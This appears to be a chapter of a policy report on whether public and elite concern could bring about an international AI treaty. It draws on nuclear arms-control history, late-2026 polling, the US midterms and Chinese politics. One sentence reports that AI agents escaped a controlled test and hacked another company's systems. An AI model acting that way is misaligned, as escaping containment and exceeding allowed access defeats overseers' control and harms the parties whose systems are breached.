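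Something like this happened to SALT II, a 1979 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, found that from 1977 to 1979, between 67% and 80% of Americans supported a SALT agreement in the abstract, but many knew very little about it. In 1977, about a third had never heard of SALT, and in 1979 a large majority could not name the countries taking part in the talks.

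Support for the actual treaty collapsed once people started arguing about it. NBC News and the Associated Press asked about it three times in 1979:

| Month | In favour | Opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| July | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| September | 43% | 50% | 7% |

Groups such as the Committee on the Present Danger campaigned against SALT II, arguing that the United States was falling behind. Public support for the treaty fell as Americans became more worried about Soviet power, though most of the fall came before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The Senate never voted on the treaty. Although Americans had turned against SALT II, 83% still said in late 1980 that it was vital for the two countries to reach an agreement limiting nuclear arms.

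Platt puts much of the blame on Jimmy Carter's administration, which often presented SALT II as a small improvement and a step towards a better treaty. This drew attention to the treaty's flaws and disappointed senators who wanted deeper cuts. Platt thinks Carter should have stressed the danger of nuclear war, which most people already wanted to reduce. If he is right, public opinion hindered SALT II partly because the treaty's supporters failed to mobilise people who agreed with them.

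The atomic talks of 1946 give a clearer example of public alarm doing harm. After news broke in February that Soviet spies were looking for atomic secrets, support for international control fell, and even some scientists became less willing to speak up for it. People were still afraid of the bomb, but they were now more afraid of the Soviet Union getting it. Later that year, Baruch put so much emphasis on abolishing the Security Council veto in atomic matters that he left himself little room to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically irrelevant, because if a major power broke the agreement, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved. But the talks would probably have failed even without the spies or Baruch's speeches.

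### Why hawkish leaders find it easier

If voters suspect that a treaty is a sign of weakness, a president with a reputation for toughness can help. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz tested this with survey experiments that asked Americans about an arms-control agreement. The president who made the agreement was either a hawk, known for distrusting rivals and relying on military strength, or a dove, readier to cooperate. The hawk found it easier to win public support.

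The usual explanation is that voters cannot judge the details of a treaty, so they judge it by who proposes it. In a hypothetical example, a voter thinks a treaty is equally likely to be good or bad for her country. She expects a hawk to sign 90% of good treaties and 10% of bad ones, and a dove to sign every good treaty and 80% of bad ones. If the hawk signs, she should think the treaty is 90% likely to be good. If the dove signs, her estimate should rise only from 50% to about 56%, because the dove would probably sign a bad treaty too.

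The "premium" in the title refers to the extra concessions that a dovish president makes to get an agreement approved. She may have to offer more defence spending, for example, to win over sceptical senators. In 2010, the Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, after Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the facilities that maintain American warheads. Such deals can win the vote but may undermine the president's aims.

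The AI equivalent of a hawk would be a leader known for supporting AI companies and wanting to beat rival countries. Voters would have good reason to listen if she said that development had become too dangerous. A president who had campaigned for years on stopping AI would persuade fewer of the people who didn't already agree with her. Worried voters might therefore elect someone who wants a treaty but has a harder time winning support for it. She might have to promise the armed forces more money for military AI, which could speed up some of the work she wanted to slow down.

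A hawk's advantage helps only if the hawk decides to seek an agreement, so it is not a reason to prefer hawks in general. A leader who thinks AI is harmless and rivals are untrustworthy will not often seek one. The experiments also concern nuclear weapons, and Americans already have some idea of what a hawk is on that issue. They may not see support for AI companies as hawkish.

### Polarisation

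A campaign to pause AI could make the issue more partisan. If one party takes up the cause, the other may oppose it for that reason alone.

In 1946, Congress was deciding whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy inside the United States. Republicans tended to side with the military, which also opposed international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think this domestic dispute probably made the two parties more divided over international control. It also took up the time of scientists who might otherwise have worked on the international control plan for the United Nations. A dispute over a domestic AI law could similarly determine which party favours an AI treaty before anyone drafts one.

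Forsberg and her colleagues tried to avoid this danger. They proposed a freeze by both countries because a one-sided halt would have appealed to fewer Americans, and they put their headquarters in St Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast. Reagan still claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. Jerry Falwell, a preacher who supported Reagan, polarised the argument with newspaper advertisements that called the campaign's members "freezeniks". But the evangelical Christians he claimed to speak for favoured a freeze by more than three to one, according to a Gallup poll cited by Maar.

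The nuclear freeze movement shows that a large campaign does not have to divide the public along party lines. It did less well in Congress, where the Senate's Republican majority opposed it. Division among senators is a more serious problem for a treaty than division among voters, and a campaign that wins over Republican voters does not necessarily win over their senators.

### Anger at data centres and lost jobs

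People may be angry about AI for reasons that have little to do with the dangers a treaty would address. A town may object to a data centre because of its noise and electricity use, and a translator may want compensation for lost work. Politicians can meet both demands without limiting the training of frontier models. The town can refuse planning permission, so the company builds elsewhere, and a tax on AI companies can fund a payment to the translator. If this satisfies voters, the pressure for a treaty may fall.

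Some of these policies might even make a treaty harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, explains that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. Barnett, who works at MIRI, warns that governments could lose track of AI chips if they spread to many small sites or to countries that refuse inspections. Protests against large data centres could contribute to that spread if companies responded by scattering their chips.

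Anger about data centres and jobs could still help advocates of a treaty. It might slow construction, and it would show politicians that voters care about AI. A senator who has already upset AI companies by voting against their data centres has less to lose by voting for a cap on training. This anger is most likely to get in the way of a treaty when governments can make an easy concession and present it as a solution.

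### Dependence on AI

Public opinion could also turn against limits as people come to rely on AI. Barnett expects the most obvious drawbacks of restraint to grow as companies, armed forces and households use AI more. People may value it as a companion or credit it with new medicines. AI companies may also promise benefits that do not yet exist. Someone waiting for a cure could then see a treaty as a threat to her life, even if she accepts that AI is dangerous.

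Barnett thinks this dependence would be difficult to reverse and would give AI companies more political influence, which they could use to encourage further dependence. He mentions a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. But he also notes that job losses and the misuse of AI could push opinion the other way. His paper describes possibilities and has no data on how the attitudes of heavy users change, so it does not show which effect will be stronger.

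Part of his answer is a treaty that bans training above a threshold but lets people keep using existing models, as long as those models are not dangerous. A teacher could keep using her current assistant but would not get its successor. This should make a treaty easier to accept, though it would not satisfy investors who had paid for data centres on the assumption that AI would keep improving. This design would also become harder to use once companies had built models dangerous enough to need restricting.

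If Barnett is right about dependence, people could grow more worried about AI and still become less willing to give any of it up, which would strengthen Holly Elmore's case against delaying public campaigns.

### Campaigning on nearer harms

One proposed response to these problems is to stop leading with human extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should instead talk about harms people can easily picture, such as losing a job or a child becoming attached to a chatbot. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

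They suggest three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be. They also engage less with information they cannot connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news reports linking a teenager's suicide to a chatbot.

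The search data are suggestive, but someone who looks up AI regulation after a suicide may want rules for chatbots rather than a limit on training. The message test also calls for some caution, since people who respond well to a message in a survey may not go to a protest. The paper is a preprint, and several of its contributors work for organisations that run or advise public campaigns.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants were generally more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms.

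The two studies are compatible, because a warning about extinction can raise people's reported concern and still be less effective than a warning about children at getting them to act. Hoes and Gilardi's result also suggests that a campaign can cover both subjects, because talking about one does not seem to distract people from the other.

The freeze campaign is the obvious counterexample to the claim that people will not mobilise over an existential threat. Its New York rally drew an enormous crowd, and almost 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was less abstract than extinction from AI, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities in the Second World War. The distinction is fair, but it implies that a visible AI disaster could make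 extinction a more effective message than it was in 2025.

A harder problem for the proposal is that concern about nearer harms may not lead to limits on frontier AI. Trippenbach and colleagues expect mobilisation over everyday harms to make AI more salient and so create demand for "structural measures" against its risks. But a parent who joins a campaign to protect children may be satisfied with an age limit on chatbots. The nuclear freeze campaigners dealt with this problem by giving their 1982 rally the theme "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", which gave people who cared about schools or poverty a reason to come while keeping a specific demand for a nuclear agreement. AI campaigners could similarly recruit people who are worried about jobs or children and still ask for a cap on training. Governments could then try to split the campaign by conceding the age limit and refusing the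 cap.

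## How worried publics and elites in democracies are about AI in late 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans already thought AI could be dangerous. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Pollsters began asking about a slowdown within days, so they collected their figures when the news was unusually alarming.

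Most of these polls measure the opinion people give when asked, which is the weakest grade of concern. There is much less evidence on how AI ranks against other issues, what people would give up to limit it, and whether they act on their worry.

### Opinions when asked

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

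Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Public First also polled adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and more than half in each country saw at least a moderate risk, the Romanian news site Digi24 reported.

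In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

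It is less clear that the events of the summer changed many minds. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online in the four days to 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error is three percentage points, so the rise may be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

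People also fear different things about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A treaty like MIRI's draft mainly addresses AI that escapes human control. Someone who fears criminals using chatbots might be satisfied with tougher policing and safety checks.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, regards the Public First results as a typical technology panic, in which people have suffered little harm so far but fear a great deal in the future. He points out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and he expects their fear to fade as they use it. The AP-NORC poll is slight evidence against this, because people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 and probably use AI more.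 But the poll did not follow the same people over time, so it can't show whether using AI changes people's opinions.

### Slow down, pause or stop

CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. Most wanted to slow AI development down, but very few wanted to stop it altogether (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*).

Poll answers depend heavily on the choices people are given. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until developers had proved it safe. Quinnipiac found that only 30% favoured stopping the development of powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, but it also offered a milder option, which 47% chose.

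| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for AI companies in the United States | Slow down 47%, stop until safety can be evaluated 30% |
| Public First, September 2026 (US sample) | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
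| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of Americans want AI development to go at least somewhat slower, made up of 47% who want it slowed and 30% who want it stopped. A campaigner could truthfully cite the total, and an AI company the 30%. The difference matters a great deal for a treaty, because MIRI's draft would halt frontier training for years, while a government could satisfy many of the 47% by making companies wait a few months for safety tests.

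Public First's question has a different problem: people who chose the pause also had to agree that today's AI is "good enough". A doctor who wants better diagnostic tools but fears losing control of AI might not have known which answer to give. In the six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 30% to 40%. Only the British figure is above half, although Digi24 describes the results as a majority for suspending development.

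In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third of respondents were unsure or gave no answer about slowing down AI. They don't yet support or oppose a treaty, and they are the people an industry campaign could most easily win over.

### Falling behind a rival

Most Americans choose safe AI development over staying ahead of other countries when pollsters ask them to pick between the two. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said the same of keeping the United States ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar result from a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

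Most people in the CBS News poll wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. That does not necessarily contradict the Reuters/Ipsos result, because people can want their country to be both careful and ahead. Respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had to choose which aim mattered more, but they were not told that caution would lose the country its lead.

Public First came closer to asking about that loss. In Britain and Canada, 53% preferred to put safety first and fall behind on AI, even if other countries might gain a technological advantage. That majority is much smaller than the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, though the polls also covered different countries. Nearly half of the Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind, even if that meant taking risks.

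These questions may understate support for a treaty. Most leave people to imagine their own country slowing down alone, but a treaty would slow its rivals too. The 1957 poll on hydrogen bomb tests and the nuclear freeze proposal both said explicitly that rivals would be included. On the other hand, the pollsters did not mention that a rival might cheat, which opponents of any real treaty would argue repeatedly.

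### What people would give up, and whom they would trust

Poll questions about slower AI development come closest to testing whether people would accept a treaty's downsides. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. But many of those in favor already wanted AI to slow down, so for them slower development was hardly a sacrifice.

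It would be more informative to ask a nurse whether she would accept a smaller pension or a longer wait for a new drug. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults also considered economic growth highly important for AI policy, which hints at how people might answer. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. A campaign against a cap on training might therefore do better by warning about jobs and pensions than about China, at least outside the Republican Party.

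There is more evidence about domestic rules. The Program for Public Consultation (2026), a research group at the University of Maryland, found that 80% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans, favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI programs and enforce regulations. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested several policies against one another. American voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever these were an option, and no regulation always lost.

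The second poll, from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, also asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed with three statements about control. Of these voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it was controllable. The wording of the statement about smarter-than-human AI is close to the aims of MIRI's draft. But people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when a survey gives no opposing argument, so the choices between policies are better evidence.

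When the Future of Life Institute surveyed Americans on who should determine how expert-level and superhuman AI develop, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. This suggests that Americans do not object to foreign experts having a say. However, an international scientific organisation need not have any power over governments, and people who trust one to give advice may not want it to inspect American data centres or shut them down.

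None of the questions in the Quinnipiac, Reuters/Ipsos, AP-NORC, CBS News or Public First results is about a binding agreement between states, and neither are the questions on the federal agency, mandatory standards or the off switch. Public First's question about falling behind mentions other countries but not an agreement with them. Support for a treaty therefore has to be inferred from related opinions. Even support that polls measure directly can be fragile, as it was for SALT II once opponents started campaigning.

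### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Americans consider AI dangerous, but they rank it below most other issues when deciding how to vote. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. AI ranked ninth among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% of whom called it very important, and twelfth among supporters of Republican candidates, 34% of whom did.

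A voter can call every issue on such a list very important, but few choose AI when pollsters make them pick. When the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked in June for the biggest issue facing the country, 1% chose AI and another 3% put it second. The cost of living was first or second for 46%.

Surveys closer to the election had similar results. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, also cites a Gallup poll in which AI and data centres ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead only of climate change. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters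 by telephone from 1 to 19 October, and that 29% called climate change extremely important, compared with 50% each for the economy and healthcare, the top two issues.

NDTV's *US Midterms* reports one exception, a September Emerson survey that put AI regulation among the most important factors in people's voting decisions, along with the war in Iran, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration. An issue's rank depends on what else is on the list, and Emerson's list may have favoured AI more than Gallup's. When Pew asked voters to name in their own words what they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29% mentioned the economy. Government ethics came second with 9%, so no more than 9% can have mentioned AI.

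These answers are hard to reconcile with the ones about extinction if people mean both literally. Public First found that 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. Anyone who expected this soon would presumably worry about it more than the price of petrol, yet only about 1% call AI the country's biggest issue. Some of the 17% may think the danger is decades away, or that no politician can do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Others may have chosen the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI.

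AI's low rank does not seem to come from ignorance. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

### The midterms of 3 November

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections on 3 November. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that the vote was largely a referendum on Trump and the economy. AI came up in the campaign mainly through data centres. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns.

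Over half of voters nationally said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. Unlike in the polls where hardly anyone chose AI, these voters could name as many major factors as they liked. CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living. Asked for their single most important issue, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

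Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, but that does not mean that data centres won the party the election. Democratic voters were already more hostile to AI, and most of those who opposed a data centre may well have voted the same way without one. Most Republicans did not want a data centre nearby either, but the issue was not important enough to stop them voting Republican.

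Opposition to data centres was nonetheless the strongest form of public concern about AI in 2026, because people acted on it. Voters in several places considered local measures to restrict data centres and passed the vast majority. Cato notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, and that some only changed planning rules or required approval for new sites. In Pew's survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while 8% liked such leaders. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them.

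These votes give politicians a reason to think that criticising AI companies is safe, though they were not votes for a limit on frontier AI. In exit polls, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi thought AI would hurt society, even though the three states vote quite differently.

People mobilised in much smaller numbers over the risk of losing control of AI. PauseAI demonstrated outside the European Parliament in Brussels in September. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows what the caption calls "a small group" with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The 1982 nuclear freeze rally in the city was far larger.

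### Party differences

American voters are less divided by party over AI than over most political subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found little partisan polarisation on AI compared with immigration, inflation and the economy. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch for AI.

The parties are further apart on how fast AI should develop. About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. In Public First's American sample, 58% of 2024 Harris voters wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. Republicans generally support controlling AI, but they are divided about the kind of limit a treaty would impose. A treaty would need the votes of some Republican senators.

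Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, though 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it. This leaves room for expert warnings to influence opinion, as Guisinger and Saunders describe, but that room may be shrinking because Trump has taken a clear position and Democratic candidates have campaigned against it, at least on data centres.

### The expert elite

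Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, also backed Amodei.

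Two Anthropic employees were blunter. A researcher resigned publicly in September over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed, put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

These people are alarmed, but they committed to much less than a treaty. An evaluator inside a company can report that a training run is dangerous but may not have the power to stop it. The two companies could make this promise without waiting for anyone else, whereas a limit on how fast they develop AI would put whichever slowed first at a disadvantage. This is presumably why Amodei's other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

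The expert elite is also divided. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused alarmists of exaggerating the dangers and opposed new regulation. Huang has an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that a cap on training would restrict. But critics also accuse the alarmed company heads of self-interest. Max Junestrand, who runs the legal AI company Legora, attributed much of the talk about AI's capabilities to marketing. In the Public First poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing.

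### The decision-making elite

Trump called the warnings a hoax soon after the company heads made them. He has opposed slowing down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. His refusal alone can keep the United States out of a treaty until he changes his mind or leaves office.

On 29 September, the White House announced its voluntary accord with leading AI companies. The timing suggests that even a president who dismisses the danger found it useful to be seen doing something, perhaps because so many voters were worried. The companies may also have wanted the accord, for example to head off stricter laws.

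Members of Congress do not divide neatly by party on AI. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump outside Congress, both called for federal action. The Republican-led House of Representatives was in recess until November, so a quick response to the September warnings was unlikely. After the midterms, some Democrats called for hearings or restrictions, and Sanders used the local votes to argue for a national ban on data centres. Cato expects Trump's White House to resist broad regulation and the federal debate to stall. The Democrats' victory makes new laws somewhat more likely, but Congress cannot open talks with another government if the president does not want them.

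Surveys of legislators' own fears would help separate what they believe from what they think voters want. The nearest available evidence is Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff. Only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% included the cost of living. The staff were judging voters' priorities, so they may have been very worried about AI themselves. They judged fairly well, since 4% of voters in Echelon's June poll ranked AI first or second. A legislator who listened to these advisers would have expected to gain few votes by championing a treaty.

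State governments have moved faster than the federal government. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up new AI oversight standards and told state agencies to study whether to require an off switch for the most advanced models. Leaders of both parties in other states have also promoted stricter controls. These politicians can regulate companies, and many of the most important ones are in California, but they cannot commit the United States to a treaty.

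In her annual speech in September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen joined the calls for a pause. She argued that if the people developing AI were clear about the danger, Europe should be too, and she invited the leading companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. But the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up, with plans to invest billions in computing power. Von der Leyen can propose laws and speak for the Commission, but member governments would have to agree to any serious commitment.

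Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was also working out a response to the warnings in September. Britain looks like one of the easier countries for a treaty, because it had the highest support for a pause in the Public First survey and ratification is simpler there than in the United States. Europe has almost no frontier AI companies (Digi24 names France's Mistral as the strongest contender), so European leaders would be asking their own industries to give up less than American leaders would. But neither Britain nor the EU could stop American or Chinese training runs by signing a treaty on its own.

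### Which of the rival claims this fits

By December 2026, broad public worry and alarm among leading experts had led to voluntary promises and proposals for domestic law, but no binding limit on frontier development. Neither the public concern expressed in polls nor the experts' alarm was enough to bring about an agreement within a few months. Treaties take years, though, so this does not show that either will fail in the end.

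People who think elite concern is enough can argue that their claim is untested, because it concerns people who can commit a state, and Trump, the most important of them, rejected the warnings. Those who think public concern is necessary can cite the polls in which AI ranked tenth or eleventh among voters' priorities, and argue that even a worried president would have struggled because voters would not have defended her against the industry. The conditional claim also fits, since governments and companies adopted undemanding measures and avoided demanding ones.

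Under the earlier model of a leader's choice, the same facts can support all of these readings. Suppose a leader is barely worried (L = 1), the public is worried (P = 5) and salience is low (s = 0.2). The left side of the formula, L + sP, is then 2. That is enough for an accord that companies hardly oppose, but far too little for a cap on training with opposition of 9. A much more alarmed leader could accept the cap even at this low salience, and a moderately alarmed one could accept it if salience rose.

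In 2026 the president was sceptical of the warnings about AI and voters gave the issue low priority, so the year's events cannot show which did more to prevent a binding agreement. If a president came to believe the warnings while voters still ranked AI near the bottom of their concerns, a binding agreement would be possible if worried elites are enough, but not if governments also need a worried public.

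## Whose concern counts in China

An American president who came to believe the warnings about AI would still need China's cooperation. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that in spring 2026, US government testers put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones. A long halt that left China out would give it time to catch up and then take the lead.

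China's leaders can join a treaty without facing a competitive election. The standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party controls the committee. It is therefore unclear whether China's leaders could ever need the public to be worried before they accept a binding AI agreement.

The Soviet Union is a counterexample to the claim that every signatory needs a mobilised public. Its leaders signed the test ban of 1963 and the INF Treaty of 1987, although their citizens could not vote them out. China's political system is no objection to the narrower claim that only democratic signatories need a worried public, since a treaty could depend on American voters and a few dozen Chinese officials.

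Chinese leaders may still face opposition to a treaty, for example from the armed forces or from provinces that have invested heavily in AI. O is therefore not zero for China in the earlier model of a leader's choice. Public concern can count too, but only as far as the leadership fears what unhappy people might do.

### How opinion reaches the leadership

Chinese leaders can't learn what people think from elections, so government offices and state media monitor social media and report to officials on what is making people angry. Censors also delete some of the angry posts. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) that censors left a good deal of harsh criticism alone but deleted posts that might bring people together in protest, even posts that supported the government.

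Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested whether the threat of protest changes what officials do. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), they sent requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 county governments. About a third replied to a plain request. The reply rate rose by roughly eight to ten percentage points when the writer hinted that people might act together or complain to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal party member made no clear difference.

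This is good evidence that local officials fear unrest, but answering a letter about welfare is very different from signing a treaty. The end of China's strict Covid controls is a more important case. In November 2022, people in several cities protested against lockdowns, and the government dropped most of its controls within weeks. However, the controls were very expensive and were already failing against a more infectious variant, so the protests may only have hastened the change.

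Fear of unrest could make Chinese leaders act on AI without making them want a treaty. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that driverless cars were taking their passengers. A city can respond to such complaints by limiting the number of driverless cars, just as an American town can refuse a data centre. A Chinese group that wanted to campaign for a pause in frontier training would also struggle to organise, because censors try hardest to stop people acting together.

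### Nationalist protest

In foreign policy, Chinese leaders have more reason to fear people who think they have conceded too much. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that allowing protests against other countries is risky for the government, because the protesters may turn on it and be difficult to stop. If it allows the protests anyway, foreign governments have reason to believe that backing down would cause it trouble at home. If it prevents them, it shows that it wants to settle the dispute.

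In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The Chinese government let angry crowds besiege the US embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and the Chinese pilot died. This time the government kept students off the streets and released the American crew after 11 days.

Weiss argues that the Chinese public constrains the leadership, but that the leadership has a lot of control over how tightly. Her evidence doesn't show that citizens can force or veto an agreement. Her cases are mostly about territory, sovereignty and national humiliation. Foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres might provoke a similar reaction, but a limit on computing that applied equally to both countries probably would not.

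Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China on territorial disputes for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of tough talk even when no action followed, and they were more accepting of restraint if the government said that waiting would bring success later. A Chinese leader could probably defend an AI treaty with similar arguments, though he would have more trouble if he had publicly promised that China would never accept limits.

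### What surveys find

In polls, Chinese people express much more positive views of AI than Americans do. The polling firm Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey by a public relations firm, 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

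These questions don't measure fear of catastrophe, since someone can like chatbots and still fear superintelligence. In April 2023, the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng and colleagues came closer to measuring it when they asked 566 people in China about the open letter that called for a six-month pause. About a third supported a pause of some kind, while about nine in ten wanted ethics and safety rules for every large model that serves the public. The sample was small and did not represent the country.

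Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. All three surveys also predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

Censorship makes the answers harder to interpret. The Chinese government promotes AI, so enthusiasm is the safe answer to give a stranger. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg measured this kind of caution in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019). They used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Some people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share of people agree with it. Robinson and Tannenberg estimated that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese government by about 25 percentage points.

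AI is a less dangerous subject than the Communist Party, so people probably hide their views on it less. Even if hidden doubts inflated support for AI by 25 percentage points, most of the Ipsos respondents would still favour it. But people can also be sincerely unworried because censors and state media have shaped what they read, and their views might change quickly if the government decided to warn them.

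### What Chinese leaders and experts say

Xi Jinping has spoken about the dangers of AI more readily than Donald Trump has. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he described AI's opportunities and risks as unprecedented and called for early-warning and emergency systems. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, he told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

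Official documents also raise the possibility that people could lose control of AI. A Chinese standards committee did so in the AI safety framework it published in September 2024 and again in a second version a year later. The framework is guidance, though, and sets no limit on training.

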